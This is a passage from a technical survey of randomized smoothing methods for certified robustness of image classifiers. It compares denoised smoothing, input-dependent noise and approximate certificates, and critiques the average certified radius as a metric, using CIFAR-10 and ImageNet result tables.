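| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Dual | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 | 3.1 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise gains over Multiscale of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, which are relative gains of about 6 percentage points each. Dual smoothing also beats a fixed σ of 1.0 at every radius. But a fixed σ of 0.5 beats dual smoothing at every radius in the table that σ = 0.5 can certify, even though its classifier had no fine-tuning. Its certified accuracy drops to zero at radius 1.75 because certification used only 10,000 noisy copies, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ, or 1.6.

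On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 gives 52% at radius 1.0 and dual smoothing gives 48%. At radius 2.0, which σ = 0.5 cannot reach, a fixed σ of 1.0 gives 24% and dual smoothing gives 17%. So dual smoothing covers a wider range of radii with one classifier, but a fixed noise level is better for someone who knows which radius matters.

The estimator seems to be the bottleneck. Before the classifier was fine-tuned, a choice between 0.25 and 0.5 gave 48% at radius 0.5, but adding 1.0 as a third option lowered this to 41%. Certification takes 22.6 seconds per image instead of the usual 14.1. Labelling the ImageNet training images took about 5,400 GPU-hours.

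Training uses no adversarial search, and a ball around the image appears only in certification. The noise level must stay constant inside that ball. A vote determines the ball's size, which is different for every image.

UCAN, by Hong and colleagues, varies the noise between pixels as well as between images. A small network takes the clean image and outputs a noise level and an offset for every pixel. The certificate assumes that both stay the same when someone perturbs the image. On CIFAR-10, UCAN reaches 77% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, about twice that of SmoothAdv.

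The assumption makes the proof easier but less useful. An attacker supplies only the perturbed image, so a deployed classifier would have to choose its noise from that image. It might not choose the same noise as it would for the original. The offset could also encode the small network's guess about the class, which the certificate would then treat as immune to attack. The 77% is therefore not comparable with ordinary certified accuracy.

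### Denoising before classification

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The classifier then receives images close to those it trained on, so it needn't learn to recognise noisy ones. The certificate still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including one that begins by removing noise. Carlini and colleagues later used pre-trained diffusion models as the denoiser. These models normally generate images by removing noise over many steps, but here a single step is faster and tends to stay closer to the original image.

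The denoised image still differs from the clean one. If the true noise is σz and the model estimates it as σẑ, the classifier receives

x + σ(z − ẑ).

Any error in the estimate remains in the image, multiplied by the noise level. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that, on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised images grew with σ, both in L2 and on a measure of perceptual similarity. They call the mismatch a covariate shift, meaning that the classifier's inputs no longer follow the distribution it was trained on.

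Fine-tuning the classifier on randomly denoised images reduces the problem. Hedayatnia and colleagues go further and look for noise that the denoiser handles badly. They draw a noise sample z, backpropagate the classification loss through the denoiser, and shift each value of z by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss. They then denoise the image and train the classifier on the result with its original label. The following results, in per cent, compare this method with random fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

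| Fine-tuning | Plain accuracy | Radius above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 39.8 | 23.0 | 9.0 |
| Random noise | 72.8 | 55.8 | 42.8 | 26.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 75.2 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 32.0 |

Random fine-tuning provides most of the improvement, and the adversarial search adds another 4 to 7 points of certified accuracy. Each figure is based on 500 test images, so a difference of 4 points could be partly due to chance, but the search improved accuracy in every comparison.

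The adversarial search within a ball therefore returns, but the ball surrounds the sampled noise instead of the image. Each noisy copy gets its own perturbation, as in CAT-RS. At σ = 0.5, shifting every value by 0.1σ moves a CIFAR-10 copy an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, which exceeds the largest radius in SmoothAdv's CIFAR-10 grid. The two distances aren't directly comparable, though, because a shift spread evenly over all pixels does less damage than one of the same length along the gradient.

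Hedayatnia and colleagues report that the search works best on MNIST with no limit on its distance, but their experiment only weakly supports Jeong and colleagues' objection. It compared an unlimited single step with one limited to 0.1, and the step itself is only 0.1 per value. If the limit applies to each value separately, as the description of the algorithm suggests, it has no effect. The average radii are consistent with this, differing by at most 0.002 at every noise level. Longer searches provide better evidence. Going from one step to four at σ = 1.0 raised the average radius from 2.834 to 2.886 and lowered plain accuracy from 95.2% to 93.8%.

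These averages can't be compared with the ACRs of other methods. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues report an average of 1.774, but their certified accuracies imply a mean of at most 1.17 over the whole test set. They seem to have averaged over only the correctly classified images.

Their MNIST accuracies should also be interpreted cautiously. At σ = 1.0, 82% of digits have certified radii above 2.25, compared with 34% for SmoothMix. The denoiser gives 80% without fine-tuning, so the adversarial search isn't the reason for the gap. A difference in pixel scale could explain much of it, since many diffusion models represent pixels from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles every distance.

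### A certificate without noisy copies

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, from April 2026, proposes a method that needs neither noise in training nor noisy copies of the image in certification. The method processes the clean image once and computes how the network's internal features would change under a very small perturbation. It assumes the features change at the same rate under the full noise and derives an approximate normal distribution for the class scores. It converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, and draws 100,000 samples from it. The share of samples in which the top class has the highest probability replaces p_A in the usual radius formula.

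Sampling ten probabilities takes far less computation than running a network. Certification takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and for one network on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, the method is 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. With σ = 0.5, the reported certified accuracy is 81% at radius 0.5 and 75% at radius 1.0.

However, the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the error from using that distribution in place of real votes. The paper's comparison suggests that the second error is very large. With real votes on noisy copies at σ = 0.5, the same kind of network, also trained without noise, classifies 8.4% of images correctly, which is worse than random guessing among ten classes. The approximation gives 85.4%. Assuming a constant rate of change is reasonable for small perturbations, but the noise here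 has a length of about 28.

Training with noise greatly improves real votes but slightly lowers the method's scores. This is another sign that the scores don't measure the robustness of the voting classifier. Training uses no perturbation ball, and the radius reported around each image is an estimate, not a proven guarantee.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table compares these results with SmoothAdv's best from 2019, in per cent. For methods with several noise levels, it shows the best result at each radius.

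| Method | CIFAR-10, above 0.5 | CIFAR-10, above 1.0 | ImageNet, above 0.5 | ImageNet, above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 58 | 38 | 56 | 45 |
| Denoiser, no fine-tuning (Sun and colleagues) | 57 | 29 | 64 | 52 |
| Denoiser, random fine-tuning (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 57 | 43 | 68 | 59 |
| Denoiser, adversarial fine-tuning (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 63 | 47 | 74 | 64 |
| UCAN, noise fixed from the clean image | 81 | 77 | 62 | 58 |
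| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, approximate votes | 81 | 75 | 58 | 47 |

The CIFAR-10 figures above 70% come from the two methods whose radii don't certify an ordinary smoothed classifier. Among the other methods, the denoiser with adversarial fine-tuning scores highest in every column, but its ImageNet figures were measured on only 100 images, so one standard error is about 5 points.

At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, a system that combines a pre-trained denoiser with a classifier and uses adversarial fine-tuning has a certified accuracy 19 points higher than SmoothAdv's. Random fine-tuning, with no adversarial search, provides 14 of those points. The system's denoiser has 552 million parameters and its classifier has 87 million, whereas SmoothAdv's ResNet-50 has about 25 million. A larger system and a pre-trained denoiser therefore seem to have increased certified radii on ImageNet more than any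 change to the ball, although adding an adversarial search to them still appears to help.

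## What larger radii on easy inputs are worth

Most comparisons between SmoothAdv, SmoothMix and their successors use the average certified radius. Sun and colleagues (ICML 2025) argue that a method can raise this average just by making a classifier more certain about easy images. The images certified beyond the training radius, which motivated SmoothMix, are easy in this sense. At σ = 0.5, a certified radius above 1.0 means that the base classifier classifies at least 97.7% of an image's noisy copies correctly. Training on more distant examples may therefore mostly enlarge radii that are already large.

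### How the average weights easy images

A classifier that returns "cat" for every image gets 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. All the noisy copies of those images get the same answer, so each image receives the largest radius that sampling allows. The other images count as zero. With N noisy copies and an error probability of α, the ACR is

(1/10) σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) grows without limit. So this useless classifier can exceed any ACR, given enough noisy copies. Sun and colleagues prove this for any number of classes K, using the fact that the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the data.

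The theorem matters little in practice if σ is fixed. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies of each image and σ = 1.0, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38, below the 0.53 from Gaussian training. It would need about 40 quadrillion copies of each image to match CAT-RS's 0.815. But more noise never changes its prediction, so at σ = 2.5 it reaches an ACR of 0.95 with the same 100,000 copies. ACR comparisons are therefore only valid between classifiers at the same noise level, which is how most papers make them.

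The slope of Φ⁻¹ matters more for real networks. With 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 1.0, raising an image's confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 means classifying nine more copies in every thousand correctly, and it adds about 0.71 to the image's measured radius. Raising another image's confidence from 0 to 0.76 adds the same amount, but it also turns a misclassified image into a correctly classified one.

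SmoothMix's lead over SmoothAdv in average certified radius (ACR) comes from easy images. Measured by the area between their certified accuracy curves in Sun and colleagues' results at σ = 0.5, SmoothMix gains about 0.06 in ACR at radii above 1.0 and loses about 0.005 below, so its whole lead comes from radii beyond SmoothAdv's training radius.

The ACR also depends on the number of noisy copies used for certification. With 100 copies and an error probability of 1%, no image can have a certified radius above 1.7σ, so any advantage at larger radii disappears. Smaller radii also become harder to certify. At σ = 1.0, a radius of 0.5 requires a confidence of 0.81 instead of about 0.70. For a network that Sun and colleagues trained themselves, this lowers certified accuracy at that radius from 36.5% to 31.6%.

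### Fewer borderline images

Sun and colleagues also compared the distribution of confidence across test images, where confidence is the share of an image's noisy copies that the base classifier gets right. On CIFAR-10, at all three noise levels, Gaussian training produces the most images above any threshold from 0.5 to about 0.65. The specialised methods produce more images above higher thresholds, but also more below 0.5.

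The table instead groups the images by certified radius, using Sun and colleagues' results at σ = 0.5. Values are percentages of test images. Gaussian training here uses four noisy copies per image, which raises its ACR from 0.525 to 0.562.

| Training | Wrong or abstained | Radius up to 0.5 | Radius 0.5 to 1.0 | Radius above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 31.3 | 23.0 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 1.0 | 34.7 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 33.7 |
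| Consistency | 35.9 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 35.9 |
| SmoothMix | 39.4 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 37.6 |
| CAT-RS | 37.7 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 38.5 |

The specialised methods have far fewer images in the middle columns. Compared with Gaussian training, SmoothMix has 22 points fewer there, 14 more above 1.0, and 8 more where the classifier is wrong or abstains. These are net changes, so they don't show which images moved where.

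The 8 points of accuracy that SmoothMix loses barely lower its ACR, because most of the lost images would have had small radii anyway. Gaussian training has higher certified accuracy only at radii below about 0.35, which lowers SmoothMix's relative ACR by about 0.015. SmoothMix's higher certified accuracy at larger radii adds about 0.19.

CAT-RS avoids this loss on ImageNet at σ = 1.0, where it matches the plain accuracy of Gaussian training and has higher certified accuracy at every other radius in the comparison. So, at least in this small sample, larger radii on easy images don't lead to worse results on difficult ones.

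*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the general radius formula can still certify some images with a confidence below one half. If the correct class gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the radius is 0.36 at σ = 1.0.

### Where the training signal comes from

To explain these shifts, Sun and colleagues compared the size of the training gradient on easy and hard images. With Gaussian training, the average gradient on easy images is 0.45 times as large as on hard ones, because the loss is close to zero on most noisy copies of an easy image. The ratio is 1.00 for SmoothAdv, 0.99 for SmoothMix and 4.28 for CAT-RS.

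All three specialised methods therefore give easy images more influence than Gaussian training does. But SmoothMix gives them no more than SmoothAdv, even though it can search four times as far at σ = 0.5. CAT-RS has by far the highest ratio, yet it searches only within 1.0 of each noisy copy. These numbers contradict the simple claim that training on more distant examples gives easy images more influence.

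The ratio also doesn't predict well what happens to the difficult images. SmoothAdv and SmoothMix have almost the same ratio, yet their plain accuracy at σ = 0.5 differs by almost 5 points. CAT-RS's accuracy is between theirs, at 62.3%. This may be partly because the size of a gradient doesn't indicate its direction. SmoothMix's mixed labels repeat the network's mistakes, so a large gradient doesn't necessarily push the network towards the right class.

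### A high average from the easy images

If the ACR mostly measures performance on easy images, training that neglects the hard ones should be able to achieve a high ACR. Sun and colleagues tested this with three changes to Gaussian training on CIFAR-10:

1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 epochs, they permanently discard every training image for which the network gets fewer than 40% or 50% of 100 noisy copies right, depending on the noise level.
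2. Every ten epochs from then on, they estimate each remaining image's certified radius from 16 noisy copies and draw images with larger radii more often. An image with all 16 copies right appears about seven times as often as one with 12 right.
3. If the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, they move the noise along the loss gradient until the network makes a mistake or the steps run out. After each step they rescale the noise to its original length, because Gaussian noise has the same probability density at every point of equal length.

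The discarding step leaves 91% of the training images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0.

The resulting ACRs at these noise levels are 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. The leads at the two lower noise levels are within the variation between training runs, but the lead at σ = 1.0 is about a hundred times the standard deviation across three runs. On ImageNet, where Sun and colleagues left out the reweighting, their method achieves 85% to 97% of the best specialised method's gain in ACR over Gaussian training.

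A large gain in ACR is therefore possible without training on the full range of images, so SmoothMix's ACR alone can't show that the fixed ball was too restrictive.

The specialised methods look less bad when the effects of the three changes are considered separately than they do in the headline result. The table gives results at σ = 0.5, as percentages except for the ACR.

| Change to Gaussian training | ACR | Plain accuracy | Radius above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.75 |
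|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 4.8 |
| Discarding | 0.627 | 68.4 | 49.5 | 29.0 | 7.0 |
| Reweighting | 0.662 | 68.1 | 50.3 | 31.7 | 9.2 |
| Discarding and reweighting | 0.672 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 32.4 | 9.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.701 | 63.4 | 49.1 | 34.5 | 16.5 |
| All three | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

Discarding a fifth of the training images and favouring the easy ones among the rest barely changes plain accuracy and improves certified accuracy at every radius above zero. The network would probably have misclassified most images like the discarded ones anyway, and fitting them may have made it less accurate on others. Plain accuracy falls when adversarial noise is added, even though that step leaves misclassified copies unchanged. But at σ = 1.0, discarding removes 42% of the images and by itself lowers plain accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

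The adversarial step has no perturbation ball, which Sun and colleagues say lets it explore a much larger space than CAT-RS. As in SmoothMix, however, the number and length of the steps limit how far the search can go. At σ = 0.5 it takes up to six steps of 0.25, so it can move each noisy copy by about 1.5. Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of distance by varying the number of steps while keeping the other two changes.

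| Steps | Farthest distance, roughly | ACR | Plain accuracy | Radius above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.719 | 66.2 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.752 | 62.0 | 50.9 | 38.6 | 19.7 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.748 | 57.0 | 48.0 | 38.7 | 23.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.732 | 54.1 | 45.9 | 37.8 | 24.6 |

Allowing a longer search lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones, much as a larger ε does in SmoothAdv. This happens even though the distance adapts to each noisy copy, because the search stops as soon as the network misclassifies the copy. At this noise level, the ACR is highest when the search is limited to a distance of 1.5. Even with a limit of 1.0, the ACR is higher than that of SmoothMix, which can search up to 4.0 from the image. The distances aren't strictly comparable, since the two methods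 use different labels and attacks.

### Known and unknown attack budgets

The obvious defence of large radii is that nobody knows how strong the attacker will be. Zhai and colleagues adopted the ACR for MACER because two classifiers are hard to compare when neither has higher certified accuracy at every radius. Averaging over the radii gives a single ranking.

Suppose the attacker's budget, the largest perturbation they can make, is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the sampling cap. The expected share of images certified against the attacker is then the ACR divided by the cap. For SmoothMix at σ = 0.5, that is 0.74/1.9, or about 39%. Someone who believes all these budgets are equally likely should therefore prefer the classifier with the higher ACR.

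A different range of budgets can reverse the ranking. If the budget is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.75, the expected share at σ = 0.5 is about 41% for SmoothMix and 38% for SmoothAdv with ε = 1.0. If the range is only 0 to 0.5, SmoothAdv leads by about 58% to 55%. But a defender who expects such small perturbations would do better with less noise. At σ = 0.25, the shares are about 67% for SmoothMix and 65% for SmoothAdv, so the noise level matters more here than the choice between the two training methods.

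When the attacker's budget r is known, the relevant metric is certified accuracy at r. Raising an image's radius from slightly above r to 3r adds nothing to security. If r is 0.5, raising an image's radius from 0.4 to 0.6 is much more useful than raising it from 1.0 to 1.8, even though the second change adds four times as much to the average certified radius (ACR).

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) illustrates the difference. It smooths classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic, and reports certified accuracy at radii of 0.05 and 0.15. On one dataset, the median certified radius rises from 0.46 at σ = 0.25 to 0.76 at σ = 0.5 and 0.96 at σ = 1.0. Certified accuracy at radius 0.05 is 76%, 79% and 67% at the same three values of σ. A defender who expects perturbations of 0.05 would therefore do best with σ = 0.5 of these. Choosing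 the largest median radius would mean using σ = 1.0, which would lower certified accuracy by 12 points.

Larger radii on easy images don't always help when the attacker's budget is unknown, either. An attacker who can choose among many images will probably choose those with the smallest radii, so raising the largest radii doesn't protect against that attacker. If the attacker must fool the classifier on one particular image, a larger radius on that image helps, but only as long as perturbations within it don't change the image's true class. Some CIFAR-10 images already seem to change class within a distance of 1.74.

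Certified accuracy at a single radius also has problems when the budget is uncertain, because the ranking of classifiers can change with the budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with four defences. When pixel values could change by at most 1/255, ordinary adversarial training had the lowest error of the four, at 38%. At 8/255 it had the highest, at 92%, while a network trained with a different robust loss had 73%. They also prove that, for any two separate sets of budgets, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that the first classifier is better than the second at every budget in one set and worse at every budget in the other.

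Risse and colleagues recommend comparing the full curves, as does *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. For attacks with no distance limit, the guide suggests the mean or median distance to an adversarial example as the most useful single number. The median certified radius is less sensitive than the ACR to larger radii on easy images. At σ = 0.5 it is about 0.50 for SmoothAdv and 0.47 for SmoothMix, so SmoothMix no longer leads. But the median is useless for comparing the specialised methods at σ = 1.0, where it is zero for all of them because each misclassifies or abstains on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images.

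### The choice of metric since the critique

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements for the ACR. If everyone certifies with the same number of noisy copies, they suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. Otherwise, they suggest the full distribution of confidence, measured with many noisy copies. One classifier is then better than another at the same noise level only if it has more images above every confidence threshold from one half upwards. By this standard, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. Neither SmoothAdv nor SmoothMix beats the other at σ = 0.5, because each has more images above some thresholds.

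Here is the best certified accuracy, in per cent, at each radius across the three noise levels in Sun and colleagues' results. SmoothAdv uses a training radius of 1.0 at the two lower noise levels and 2.0 at σ = 1.0.

| Training | Plain accuracy | Radius above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 | Above 2.0 | Above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
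| SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 13.4 |
| SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Gaussian with all three changes | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 16.1 |

To expose the ACR's weakness, Sun and colleagues devised a training method that deliberately neglects hard images. That method also scores best on the recommended metric at every radius except zero. Neglecting hard images therefore looks less harmful, at least for defenders who can choose the noise level to suit their radius. An image that is hard at σ = 1.0 may be easy at σ = 0.25, and a defender concerned with small perturbations would use the lower noise level.

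SmoothMix's clearest lead over SmoothAdv in this table is 4 points, around radius 1.0, but that lead disappears against Salman and colleagues' run with the larger ball at σ = 0.5.

Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of the critique, but researchers still use the ACR. Hedayatnia and colleagues claimed a new state of the art on it in September 2025. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it alongside certified accuracy and analyses how both fall when certification uses fewer noisy copies.

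Averages remain common in benchmarks too. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), which tests networks with learnable activation functions, reports the mean certified radius and certified accuracy at L2 distances of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. These thresholds are often used to limit the change in each pixel value, but they are tiny as L2 distances. Changing a single pixel value by 8 of its 255 steps already reaches the largest one. For every network, certified accuracy falls by less than 2 points between the smallest and largest thresholds, so only the mean radius gives much information about larger perturbations.

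Other recent papers rely on certified accuracy at several radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) compares methods at preset radii for each noise level. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) chooses the noise level that gives the highest certified accuracy at each radius, as Sun and colleagues recommend. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which evaluates networks using attacks, argues for showing accuracy over the full range of perturbation sizes.

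Some papers examine images whose results an average can hide. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) reports certified accuracy for the class where it is lowest, which would be zero for the constant "cat" classifier. *RRISE* separately examines images with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.75, for which a small error in the estimated confidence can determine whether they are certified.

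So many measures are in use that people deploying a classifier can't easily tell which results matter. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and it lists the lack of clear criteria for evaluating certification methods among the field's main gaps.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, a later paper by Sun and colleagues, reports certified accuracy at each radius instead of the ACR. In one experiment, they send each image either to a denoising system at σ = 0.25 or to the network from their critique, trained mostly on easy images, at σ = 1.0. They chose that network for its performance at large radii. This pair gives a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than weaker classifiers at the same noise levels. A network that does well only on easy images can therefore be valuable if another classifier handles the difficult ones.
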